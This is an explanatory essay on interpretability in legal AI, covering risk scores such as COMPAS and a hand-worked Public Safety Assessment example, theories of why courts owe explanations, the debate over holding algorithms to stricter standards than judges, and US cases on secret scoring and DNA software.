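# Interpretability in Legal AI: Whether It Is Required, and What It Does for Trust and Adoption

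## What makes a legal AI system interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a computer model turns inputs into outputs. The term belongs to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software derives its rules from past examples rather than from a programmer. Courts, police forces, law firms and public agencies now use such software in work that can cause someone to lose money or liberty. Many people think any system used in that work must be interpretable, because law operates by giving reasons that the other side can check and challenge. Many also expect interpretability to lead the public to trust these systems and the legal professions to adopt them. Others argue that a court mainly needs to know how often a system is right, and that testing can establish this even if no one understands how the system works.

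Legal AI systems are easiest to sort by their output. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date, and a judge may see one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Forensic software produces findings about evidence, such as how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Outcome prediction systems forecast how a court will rule. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text, produce prose, such as an answer to a research question, a draft contract, or a summary of the filings for a judge. Porębski (2024), in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary* (XAI is short for explainable AI), mentions risk scores, ruling prediction, and SaulLM-7B, a language model built for law, among the tools that could support lawyers and judges.

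The form of a legal AI system's output affects how much a reader can check without examining the model. A number on its own gives the reader nothing to inspect, so answering any question about it requires examining the model. A lawyer reading a legal memo can look up the cases it cites without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, although doing so reveals little about why the network chose those cases.

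### Secret or complicated

People call a system a black box when they cannot follow how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the term covers both functions that are too complicated for any human to understand and functions that their owners keep secret.

The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. NAPSA, the American association of pretrial services agencies, quotes researchers who complain that the owner "refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". When R Street Institute (2023), a US think tank, compared the inputs of several risk tools, it could give only broad headings for COMPAS, such as family, substance use and living situation. Yet COMPAS may not be complicated.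 According to Rudin, experts designed it from surveys without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that a person could follow the formula if the company released it. Outsiders have not seen the formula, so this is an inference from documents.

The roughly seven billion numerical weights of SaulLM-7B, a language model for legal text, are public, but nobody can tell from them why the model wrote a particular sentence.

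Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Secrecy is a legal and commercial obstacle. A court can order disclosure, under a confidentiality order if necessary, and a public agency can refuse to buy a tool whose formula it may not publish. Disclosure does very little about complexity, because an expert who receives a model's seven billion numbers still can't explain how it works. The remedies for complexity are technical, and the options are to build a simpler model, attach an explanation, or test the results without trying to follow the mechanism. Some products are both secret and complex, and a disclosure order removes only the secrecy.

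### What the terms mean

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of interpretability (*Clarifying Model Transparency*, 2025). One reason is that what a reader can understand depends partly on their expertise (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning*, 2020). Rudin thinks there can never be a single definition, because each field needs its own.

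Even so, a working usage has emerged. An interpretable model, also called a glass box or white box, is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. Examples include a table of points and a list of three if-then rules. In practice, the designer has restricted the model's form, often by keeping it short; Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Bibal and colleagues note that many authors long used "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but that the meanings are now diverging. "Interpretable" increasingly refers to models that people can understand as they stand, and "explainable" to black boxes that come with some outside aid. The difference matters to anyone reading a vendor's marketing,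 since a vendor can truthfully call a system explainable when no one can follow the system itself.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Clarifying Model Transparency* associates interpretability with how a model works in general, while *Transparent AI* (2025) associates explainability with why the model made a particular decision. A court administrator choosing a risk tool wants to know how it weighs age against criminal record for everyone. A defendant wants to know why their own score is a 4. A short, readable model provides both explanations. Even a large set of explanations of single decisions may not show how the model works in general, because the next case might depend on a factor that none of the earlier ones involved.

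An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, rather than a plausible story about it. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Age and record correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. That rule would be a false explanation, because the first model never uses race.

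Recent work tries to make this idea measurable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examines language models' explanations of their own answers and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a related input. Rudin's race rule fails that test because changing only the defendant's race leaves the prediction unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for explanations that score the relevance of each input. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters the input, and the model's training must have included similar changes. Without the second condition, a researcher could delete half the words in a sentence and learn mostly how the model handles mangled sentences.

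A justification, unlike an explanation, consists of the legal and factual grounds that support a decision, whatever process produced it. According to Bibal and colleagues, European judges must state all the factual and legal grounds of a judgment and answer the parties' arguments. Porębski similarly writes that decision-makers are legally expected to provide at least declared motives for a decision, even where no one can reconstruct what went on in their brains. Even a complete and faithful explanation of a risk score can therefore fail to justify detention, because knowing exactly how a defendant came to score 4 does not show whether the law permits detaining someone with that score.

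### Porębski's three levels

Porębski sorts machine-learning systems for courts into three groups by how well a person can understand how they work. White boxes are interpretable by design and small enough to interpret in practice. Grey boxes are black boxes with post-hoc explanations good enough to show, at least approximately, how the model reached its result. Full black boxes have no such explanation, either because nobody has made one or because nobody can, for instance because they lack the computing power. This group also includes systems whose explanations are known to miss most of what the model does.

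A legislator could set the rule at any of these levels by accepting any system, requiring at least an adequate added explanation, or requiring white boxes. Porębski would bar full black boxes from judging and require white boxes in criminal cases.

He adds a caveat about the top level. He writes that a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction, would be incomprehensible to almost everyone if it had 10,000 nodes, including experts in machine learning, even though textbooks present decision trees as a model of transparency. The name of the method therefore does not determine which level a system belongs to. If the tree is evenly balanced and each question has two answers, though, any single defendant passes through only a dozen or so questions, and a lawyer could read that path in a minute. Rudin also allows for logical models that are large as a whole but give a small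 explanation in each case. A defendant could therefore see how such a tree reached a prediction in their case, even though an administrator could not understand the whole tree.

Porębski's scale measures complexity but doesn't account for secrecy. A simple points table would count as a white box because of its design, even if a company refused to publish it. The defendant would then learn no more from it than from a neural network.

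### A risk score worked by hand

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a points table that its owners publish. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the courts that use it. The PSA uses nine facts about an arrested person to give separate estimates for missing a court date, for a new arrest and for a new violent arrest while the case is pending. The new-arrest score uses seven of these facts.

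Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for a non-violent offence. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanour conviction, also non-violent. He has no felony record, has never missed a court date, and has never been sentenced to 14 days or more in jail. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The last column shows the same man arrested at 23.

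| Fact | Points available | Aged 21 | Aged 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 0 | 0 |
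| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total points** | 0 to 13 | **6** | **4** |

A second table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A total of 0 gives a score of 1, 1–2 gives 2, 3–4 gives 3, 5–6 gives 4, 7–8 gives 5, and 9 or more gives 6. The 21-year-old therefore scores 4, but at 23 he scores 3.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) shows how outcomes differed across that one step in 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts of New Mexico. Of the people who scored 3, 79.7% had no new arrest or charge while their case was pending, compared with 71.9% of those who scored 4. These are rates for groups. Multnomah County in Oregon, which has run its own validation of the PSA, cautions that the tool does not give the actual probability that a particular person will miss court or face a new arrest.

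Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibits courts from calculating the official score by hand and requires an automated system, to avoid human error. It also requires every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors, which makes it possible to check the automated score by hand.

### What a defence lawyer could check

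The young man's lawyer can use that list and the table to start by checking the facts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) defines each one closely. A charge counts as pending if the earlier case is in a deferred-prosecution programme, but not if the man entered a diversion programme before prosecutors filed any charge. If a clerk confused the two, the correct total is 3 points instead of 6, and the score drops to 3. If a court has expunged the old misdemeanour, the total falls only to 5 and the score stays at 4, so the error is not worth a hearing for this score, though correcting it would lower his separate score for missing court from 3 to 2. The lawyer can also see that a 20-day jail sentence for the misdemeanour would have raised the total to 8 and the score to 5, unless the judge had suspended the sentence and no court ever activated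 it.

The lawyer can also see what the score leaves out. The PSA's new-arrest score ignores the seriousness of the current charge and whether the defendant has a job or a family. Rudin reports that COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges who use it do not know this. Some of the PSA's rules look harsh. For example, a defendant who missed court because he was in hospital still gets the points, although under the manual, staff can tell the judge about the circumstances. But because the rule is published, an advocate can quote it and argue about it.

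Published weights also let outsiders check whether the data justify the points given to each factor. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson (2024) examined 22,387 cases from New Mexico's most populous county and found a correlation of −0.016 between the age factor and new criminal activity, which they could not distinguish from zero. The local data therefore gave almost no support for the two points that raised the 21-year-old's score from 3 to 4. But age was the strongest predictor of new criminal activity in the two other districts of the 2025 study. A lawyer in Bernalillo County could cite the first finding to a judge, while a prosecutor could cite the second in reply.

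Even a fully published model can leave some questions unanswered. The table gives a pending charge three times the weight of a felony conviction, with no explanation. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot understand, from nonintuitive models, whose rules are clear but make no obvious sense. They argue that the second problem calls for an account of how the developers built the model, which a better description of the rules will not provide.

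Suppose the same score of 4 came from a complex but open model, such as a neural network given the same seven facts. The lawyer could still correct a wrong fact. With a copy of the software, she could change the age to 23, run it again and see the new score. But she could not follow how the facts combined, and she would need a great many trial runs to tell whether a pending charge counts for more against a young man than against an old one.

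If the model were secret, the defence would have only the answers entered into it, and perhaps not all of those. They could find a mistake and still be unable to show that it mattered. In slides for a talk, Rudin (2021) gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Such mistakes are probably common. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin notes that if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, over half of all surveys will contain an error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. For the PSA's nine factors it is about 9%, and the PSA report shows the defence all nine.

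When a model is opaque, two kinds of post-hoc explanation usually substitute for a readable table. A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change.

Attribution and counterfactual explanations are both easy to work out on the PSA, but they give the young man different information. By attribution, three of his six points came from the pending charge, two from his age and one from the old conviction, so the conviction accounts for a sixth of the total. By counterfactual, he would still have scored 4 without the conviction, because 5 and 6 points convert to the same score. Anyone with the table can see why both are true. A defendant who received only the attribution might spend his hearing on the conviction, even though removing it would not change his score.

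## Why should a machine's part in a legal decision be explained at all?

Whether the young man should receive the attribution, the counterfactual or the whole points table depends on why the court should explain anything to him. Legal writers offer four main reasons. An explanation helps people find and correct mistakes. It treats the person in front of the court with respect, and helps that person take part in the case as an equal member of the community. It also lets everyone else judge whether the state is using its power in a way it can defend. Writers often combine these reasons, but courts that acted on different ones could buy quite different software.

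*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) shows that different reasons for explanation can lead to very different requirements. It takes several theories of what makes a legal procedure fair and works out what each implies for three practical questions: whether an explanation should be general, covering how the system works and how well it performs, or specific to one output; whether it must be faithful; and whether a court should give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model.

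| Purpose of explaining | General or specific | Faithful? | Interpretable model at a cost in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors at an acceptable cost | Mostly specific | Yes, or it is of little use | Only if total costs do not rise |
| A correct decision as a right | Specific | Yes | Not if it makes wrong decisions substantially likelier |
| Respect for a rational person | Specific | A plausible approximation will do | Not needed |
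| Equal standing in the community | Specific, and easy to understand | Not necessarily | Not needed |
| Metikoš and van Domselaar's own view | Specific | Yes | Sometimes |

Every theory in the table favours specific explanations. ADELE, a pilot tool that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, offers only a general one. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and writes out reasons for each label. Those reasons are specific but may not be faithful. The theories disagree about whether an explanation must be faithful, and the answer largely determines whether a court needs an interpretable model or whether a post-hoc explanation is enough.

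### Finding mistakes

One reason to explain a legal decision is that judges and machines both make mistakes. Someone who can read the grounds for a decision is more likely to notice a mistake, and courts can then correct it on appeal. Having to give reasons can also prevent mistakes. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, an English case that Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) discuss in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, the Court of Appeal observed that this requirement concentrates the mind and makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence.

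Under this argument, explanation is valuable only for what it achieves. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, held that legal procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. On that basis, an explanation is worth requiring when the chance that it exposes an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, exceeds the cost of producing it. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the consequences, some of them uncomfortable. A court might explain a ruling that sets an important precedent but not a traffic fine. It might even use an error-prone system that no one can explain, if the system saved enough of the judges' time. The case for explanation is stronger when a tool is widely used, because even a fault that does little harm in each case can do a lot of harm in total.

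Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) wrote *Accountability of AI Under the Law* for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They identified three conditions under which American society and law already demand explanations from people: the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would allow someone to act on it, and there is some reason to suspect an error. They stress that explanations take time. A newly qualified doctor has to explain diagnoses to a senior colleague, but an experienced doctor does not, because the experienced doctor makes fewer mistakes and has more valuable time. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design, so no one needs an explanation.

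The requirement of suspicion is awkward for opaque tools, because a defendant who sees only a score of 4 has little to be suspicious about. He may need some explanation of the score to meet the requirement.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz think a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The young man can answer all three from the PSA's published table.

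An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none for a litigant looking for errors, because it directs them to a factor that hardly mattered. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue against making explainability a moral or legal requirement, partly because they think the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind an automated decision. Someone who wants explanations in order to correct errors can accept that criticism and still conclude that courts should use models that can be understood without an added explanation.

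Litigants may also be unable to use an explanation to correct errors. Metikoš and van Domselaar report the charge of a "transparency fallacy", according to which most litigants and their lawyers lack the skill to audit an AI system, however much information they receive about it. This is a serious problem for a neural network but much less so for a points table like the PSA's, which a lawyer can check by hand.

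### What a court owes the person

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with the law on his side has a right to win even if society loses overall. A procedure that keeps total costs low may still give one defendant a wrong result. A pure cost calculation gives him no ground for complaint, but in Dworkin's view the wrong judgment does him a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. Dworkin left it to democratic decision how much to spend on preventing that harm, and did not infer a right to the most accurate procedure possible.

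Metikoš and van Domselaar class this as a rights-based theory that still focuses on outcomes. An explanation matters because it helps the litigant get the correct decision, so it has to be specific and faithful, much as in Posner's approach. But here a court could not excuse an uncorrected error by pointing to the hours its software saved. The same reasoning counts against an interpretable model that would get substantially more cases wrong.

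The argument from dignity is that a court owes a person reasons even when its decision is right and nothing she could say would change it. Its premises are that people are rational agents who can understand and respond to reasons, and that a state which coerces such a person without giving reasons treats her, in the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw's phrase, as "a mere object of the law or political power".

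Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject the view, held by some writers, that a description of how programmers built and tested a system would satisfy this duty. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit. When the applicant asks why, the official explains who appointed her, under which law, and how she tries to avoid bias. All of this could be true and informative, but it doesn't tell the applicant why she refused the benefit. In their view, a description of a training dataset likewise fails to give a defendant an answer.

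Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that someone who values explanations for the sake of dignity can accept an unfaithful one. Litigants argue with the reasons a judge states, whether or not those reasons led to the decision, so an approximation that gives them something to argue about may be enough. But a profiling tool could discriminate by ethnicity and come with a plausible explanation that denies it, and it is hard to see how giving a litigant a false account respects her as a rational agent. The best defence is that the judge also has only the approximation, so the judge and the litigant reason from the same information, but this works only if the court tells her that it is an approximation.

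### Standing in the community

Relational theorists think the dignity argument rests on an idealised litigant who is calm and articulate and has time to spare. They start from the idea that people's sense of their own worth depends heavily on how others, including courts and the police, treat them. They draw on psychological research, much of it by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, which found that people care about fair procedure whether or not they win. One explanation is that people take fair treatment as a sign that the group values them as members. Being able to contest a decision and have someone listen is therefore part of being an equal in the community.

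The philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie call this "voice", and they apply the term even when the person has no chance of influencing the outcome. An explanation supports voice only if its recipient can understand it. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of a litigant who asks how a system applied the benefit rules to her situation and is told that a neural network breaks inputs into tokens. The answer is accurate, but it doesn't help her argue her case.

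They also point to scandals in which public bodies wronged people with little power to fight back, including the Dutch childcare benefit affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt calculated supposed welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across fortnights. Anyone who knew about this method could have understood it, so complexity was not what stopped people from defending themselves.

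If the aim is for litigants to feel heard and see that the authorities mean well, a kind and clear explanation could achieve it even while misdescribing the system. Metikoš and van Domselaar recognise this danger and modify the theory. They argue that treating litigants as equals includes giving them an effective chance to correct errors, whatever their education or income, and that this requires specific, faithful explanations from interpretable models. They would sometimes accept lower accuracy for that, and suggest that litigants who can contest a system effectively may make up some of the loss. They offer no measurements, so it is unclear whether litigants would catch enough errors to compensate.

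### Public power needs public reasons

The remaining argument concerns everyone, including people who will never appear in court. A court can order people to pay or go to jail without their agreement. Its right to do so depends on a justification that others can inspect and dispute. If a decision rests partly on an output no one can explain, that part of the justification is missing. American defendants have a related constitutional argument, that a person must have notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it.

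*Algocracy in the Judiciary* (Flórez Rojas, 2025) divides legitimacy into normative correctness and the social acceptance that comes from trust. The argument from public justification concerns correctness. A court could be widely trusted by the public and still be unable to defend what it does.

Officials must also publicly justify choices they make long before any case arises. Strandburg (2019) argues in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the debate has concentrated on explanations to the people affected, although explainability matters just as much for designing decision systems. Automated tools appeal to agencies that spread responsibility for large numbers of cases across many officials. Someone must still be able to defend the rules those officials apply, and general explanations help with that, even though they do little for an individual defendant.

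Sarid and Ben-Zvi also argue that if a statute requires an official to assess how dangerous a person is, she must be able to show how she assessed this person, and an unexplained prediction leaves a gap in her account. The gap would be smaller if the statute expressly allowed her to use such predictions, but most statutes do not. The sociologist Max Weber described modern life as "disenchanted", meaning that people believe they could find out how things work if they wished to. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that widespread use of inscrutable tools might reverse this, so that people live under decisions that experts assure them are rational but nobody can explain. They present this as a danger rather than a forecast, and they exempt tools whose output a person can check independently, such as software that matches a face to a photograph.

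*The AI Judge* (De Oliveira, 2026) says that the need for public justification limits how far courts may use AI. After comparing Brazil, the United States, the European Union and China, it argues that giving reasons is part of what makes an act judicial. A court's authority to bind the parties depends on a justification that is specific to the case, open to review, and written by a human judge who can defend it. A more accurate statistical system would still not meet this requirement, because it produces correlations rather than a justification. Courts could therefore lawfully use tools that support a decision but not tools that replace it, and the test is whether human-written reasoning remains the operative legal act.

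This limit requires little of the software, which can stay a black box as long as a human writes the reasons that count. It is also hard to enforce. A court in Rotterdam has run a pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal judgments. The reasoning is human if the judge decides the case and then closely rewrites the draft, but not if the judge signs whatever the model produces, and the two judgments could read the same. De Oliveira's point about correlations also fits a risk score better than a draft judgment, which at least has the form of reasoning about the case.

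### The double-standard objection

Human judges may also lack the transparency asked of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019) argue that people greatly overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hunches and first impressions drive many judgments, and people then invent reasons that they sincerely believe are the real ones. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. They add that a judge may decide what result is fair and then look for a precedent to support it, and that appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witness to believe.

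The objection is that demanding to inspect software is a double standard, because society accepts human judges although no one can inspect how their brains reach a verdict. Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanations. They think the explanations should take the form people use with one another, naming the considerations that mattered and how much they counted. Attributions and counterfactuals would qualify. In one of their examples, a driver is told that she would have paid the cheapest insurance rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. They oppose a rule that would make a court give up a better system for a worse one merely because people can look inside the worse one.

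The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes researchers who similarly suggest that holding accurate but inscrutable algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people may harm social welfare. The magazine's writer points out that this depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone would have to show for each use.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and software pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing, as we might say of a person, would not help anyone prevent the next crash, because the fault lay in a design that let a single sensor have such an effect. Engineers can examine and change a system's design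 in ways that are not possible with a judge's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that we are more responsible for how algorithms decide than for how other people do, and that stricter standards for algorithms should be the default.

The argument applies quite well to law. Suppose a programmer mistakenly set a risk tool to count diversion programmes as pending charges. Each defendant would receive a sensible-sounding reason, that he has a charge pending, but for some it would be false. Only someone who looked at how the tool worked would see why the error kept recurring.

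Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons that people could understand. An image classifier, for example, may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Any explanation in everyday terms is then an approximation, and no one can check whether it is faithful. This affects fewer legal tools than it might seem to, because everyone understands the inputs to a typical risk score, such as age and criminal record. Language models are more like the image classifier. Günther and Kasirzadeh propose explaining the design of such systems instead, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi's benefits applicant found that kind of explanation useless. Explaining the design therefore helps a regulator looking for faults more than it helps a defendant who wants to know why he is in jail.

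Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that the kind of opacity matters more than the amount. Human opacity is stable and similar from person to person. Human racism, for instance, is at least predictable. AI systems differ with their data and goals and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that a plausible explanation would conceal. This argument is much stronger for a language model that its vendor replaces every few months than for a fixed table of nine factors. Hill accepts that the difference might disappear for a kind of AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. The argument therefore supports long observation at least as much as it supports interpretability.

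### Motives or grounds?

A separate reply is that the objection compares the wrong things. Sarid and Ben-Zvi agree that no one can trace a decision through a judge's neurons, but say that no court has ever wanted to. Courts look for motivating reasons, the considerations that the decision-maker believed supported the decision and acted on. These differ from both causes in the brain and the reasons that really support an action. A lactose-intolerant man who refuses a cake because he wrongly thinks it contains milk has a motivating reason but not a good one. People can usually state their motivating reasons, and although they sometimes lie or deceive themselves, lawyers have long experience of detecting this. An inscrutable algorithm has no motivating reasons to state. Sarid and Ben-Zvi consider this a drawback, but think greater accuracy will often outweigh it.

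Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that the quality of the justifying reasons matters, not the motives behind them. An official who explains a decision speaks for an institution, and her private motives may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision in law. In their view, an AI system that can produce reasons as good as a person's meets the existing legal standard, even if nobody can follow its workings. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2020) had earlier proposed continually checking AI-supported decisions against that human standard with an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, adds that keeping the human standard leaves the agency fully responsible for the decision and lets people question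 it in ordinary language.

Both sides can find support in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about adding a citizenship question to the American census. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The Court accepted that the evidence could have supported the question, but still sent the decision back because the official reason looked like a pretext. The sincerity of the stated reason therefore mattered, as well as the grounds for the decision.

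Suppose a judge detains the young man mainly because an opaque tool gave him a 4. The judge could write that he has a charge pending and an earlier conviction. Those grounds might be adequate, and an appeal court could assess them without knowing anything about the tool, but they would not be the main reason he is in jail. A judge who cited the score instead could not explain why the man scored 4. Slosser and Olsen seem right that a court need not explain the mind of the person who decides. But when a score is one of the grounds for a decision, the court cannot explain its grounds without explaining the score.

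### Which arguments survive

The comparison with human judges weakens the argument from dignity most. If a judge can respect a defendant by giving reasons that no one can check against the judge's actual thinking, it is hard to insist that respect requires showing how the software works. The defendant can still claim a right to specific reasons and to candour about what the court relied on, including the fact that it used a score it could not explain.

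The objection has little force against the relational argument, which never depended on judges being transparent. But the relational argument gives little support to interpretable models, because a court could use a black box and still listen carefully and write in plain language. Metikoš and van Domselaar arrive at a case for interpretable models only by adding that people must be able to contest a decision effectively, which is a form of error correction.

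The argument for public justification still holds in a narrower form. Published reasons are useful even when they are insincere, because others can quote them, appeal against them and hold the court to them in the next case. The public can demand an official who can defend every ground the court relied on. A court could meet that demand by using a readable tool, or by ensuring that an opaque one plays no part in the grounds for its decision.

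Error correction is the reason for explanation that best withstands criticism. An appeal court can reverse a judgment whose stated grounds do not support it, whatever the judge was really thinking, but a bare score has no stated grounds to examine. A fault in a tool also recurs across cases, and engineers can repair it once someone finds it. Dworkin's version of the argument holds up for the same reasons, and adds that a court may not disregard the people whose cases it decided wrongly. But neither version favours explanation over other ways of finding errors. If testing exposed more errors than reading a model does, or did so with fewer resources, the argument from error correction would favour testing.

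## What have American courts demanded of opaque software?

A defendant who wants to check software for errors needs a legal right to see something of how it works. American defendants have looked for that right in two bodies of law. The constitutional guarantee of due process bars the government from taking someone's life, liberty or property without notice and a fair chance to respond. The rules of evidence require prosecutors to satisfy a judge that a new scientific method is reliable before a jury hears its results. Defendants have had more success with the evidence rules, but those rules generally don't apply at sentencing, where judges see many risk scores.

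### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American ruling on a risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee an officer and to using a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

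Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a death sentence because the judge had used a report that the defence never saw in full. The Wisconsin court thought Loomis's position was different because he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including one that put his earlier arrests at 12. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other information showed the scores to be inaccurate.

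This answers a complaint about wrong inputs, but Loomis also objected to the formula. His expert testified that the sentencing judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also said COMPAS counted being male as a risk, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Because the method was secret, neither side could prove its account. The court approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made the predictions more accurate.

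The court did restrict what judges may do with the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, largely because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

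The warnings are accurate, but it is hard to see how a judge should use them, since they don't show how far a particular score is off or in which direction. The limits on use are also less strict than they look, because a judge who decides that a defendant is too dangerous to supervise in the community has more or less decided to imprison him.

The obstacle in *Loomis* was secrecy. If Rudin is right that a person could follow the COMPAS formula, Northpointe could have solved most of the problem by publishing it.

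A federal court in Texas was less tolerant of a secret score that could lead to people losing their jobs. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results, and treated low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. The company that owns EVAAS kept the code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their ratings. Correcting one teacher's data also meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's rating.

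The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their ratings. He did not think the company had to reveal its code. If a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to strike down the agency's policy and leave the trade secret protected. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling was therefore only preliminary, but it is the clearest American example of a judge treating a score that people cannot check as a failure of due process.

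### DNA software that only its maker had read

Courts have argued longest over software that interprets DNA. Traditional analysis works well on a sample from one person, but a smear on a gun may hold tiny amounts of DNA from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software models the ways such a mixture could have arisen and reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unrelated person had. One of the main programs is TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, whose co-founder Mark Perlin often testifies about its results.

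In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a state trooper appealed to the Pennsylvania Superior Court against his conviction for murdering a dentist whose estranged wife he lived with. He objected to Perlin's testimony, partly because no outside scientist could replicate a method contained in proprietary software. According to a later Pennsylvania court document on Cybergenetics' website, the court answered that scientists can validate a computerised process without its source code, the text that programmers write, and that TrueAllele had passed tests in peer-reviewed studies. The court added that the company could not market the program if it were available for free. That is true, but Foley only needed one expert to see the code, which would not have required making it free to everyone.

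New York's highest court reached a similar result ten years later in *People v Wakefield* (2022), which concerned TrueAllele. New York uses the Frye test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted by scientists in its field. In 2020 the court had ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted a different program's output without a full hearing on general acceptance, according to *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022). In *Wakefield*, the trial judge had held that hearing and admitted TrueAllele's output, and the court found no abuse of discretion. It acknowledged a legitimate concern that the developer had taken part in many of the validation studies, but thought the evidence of reliability outweighed it.

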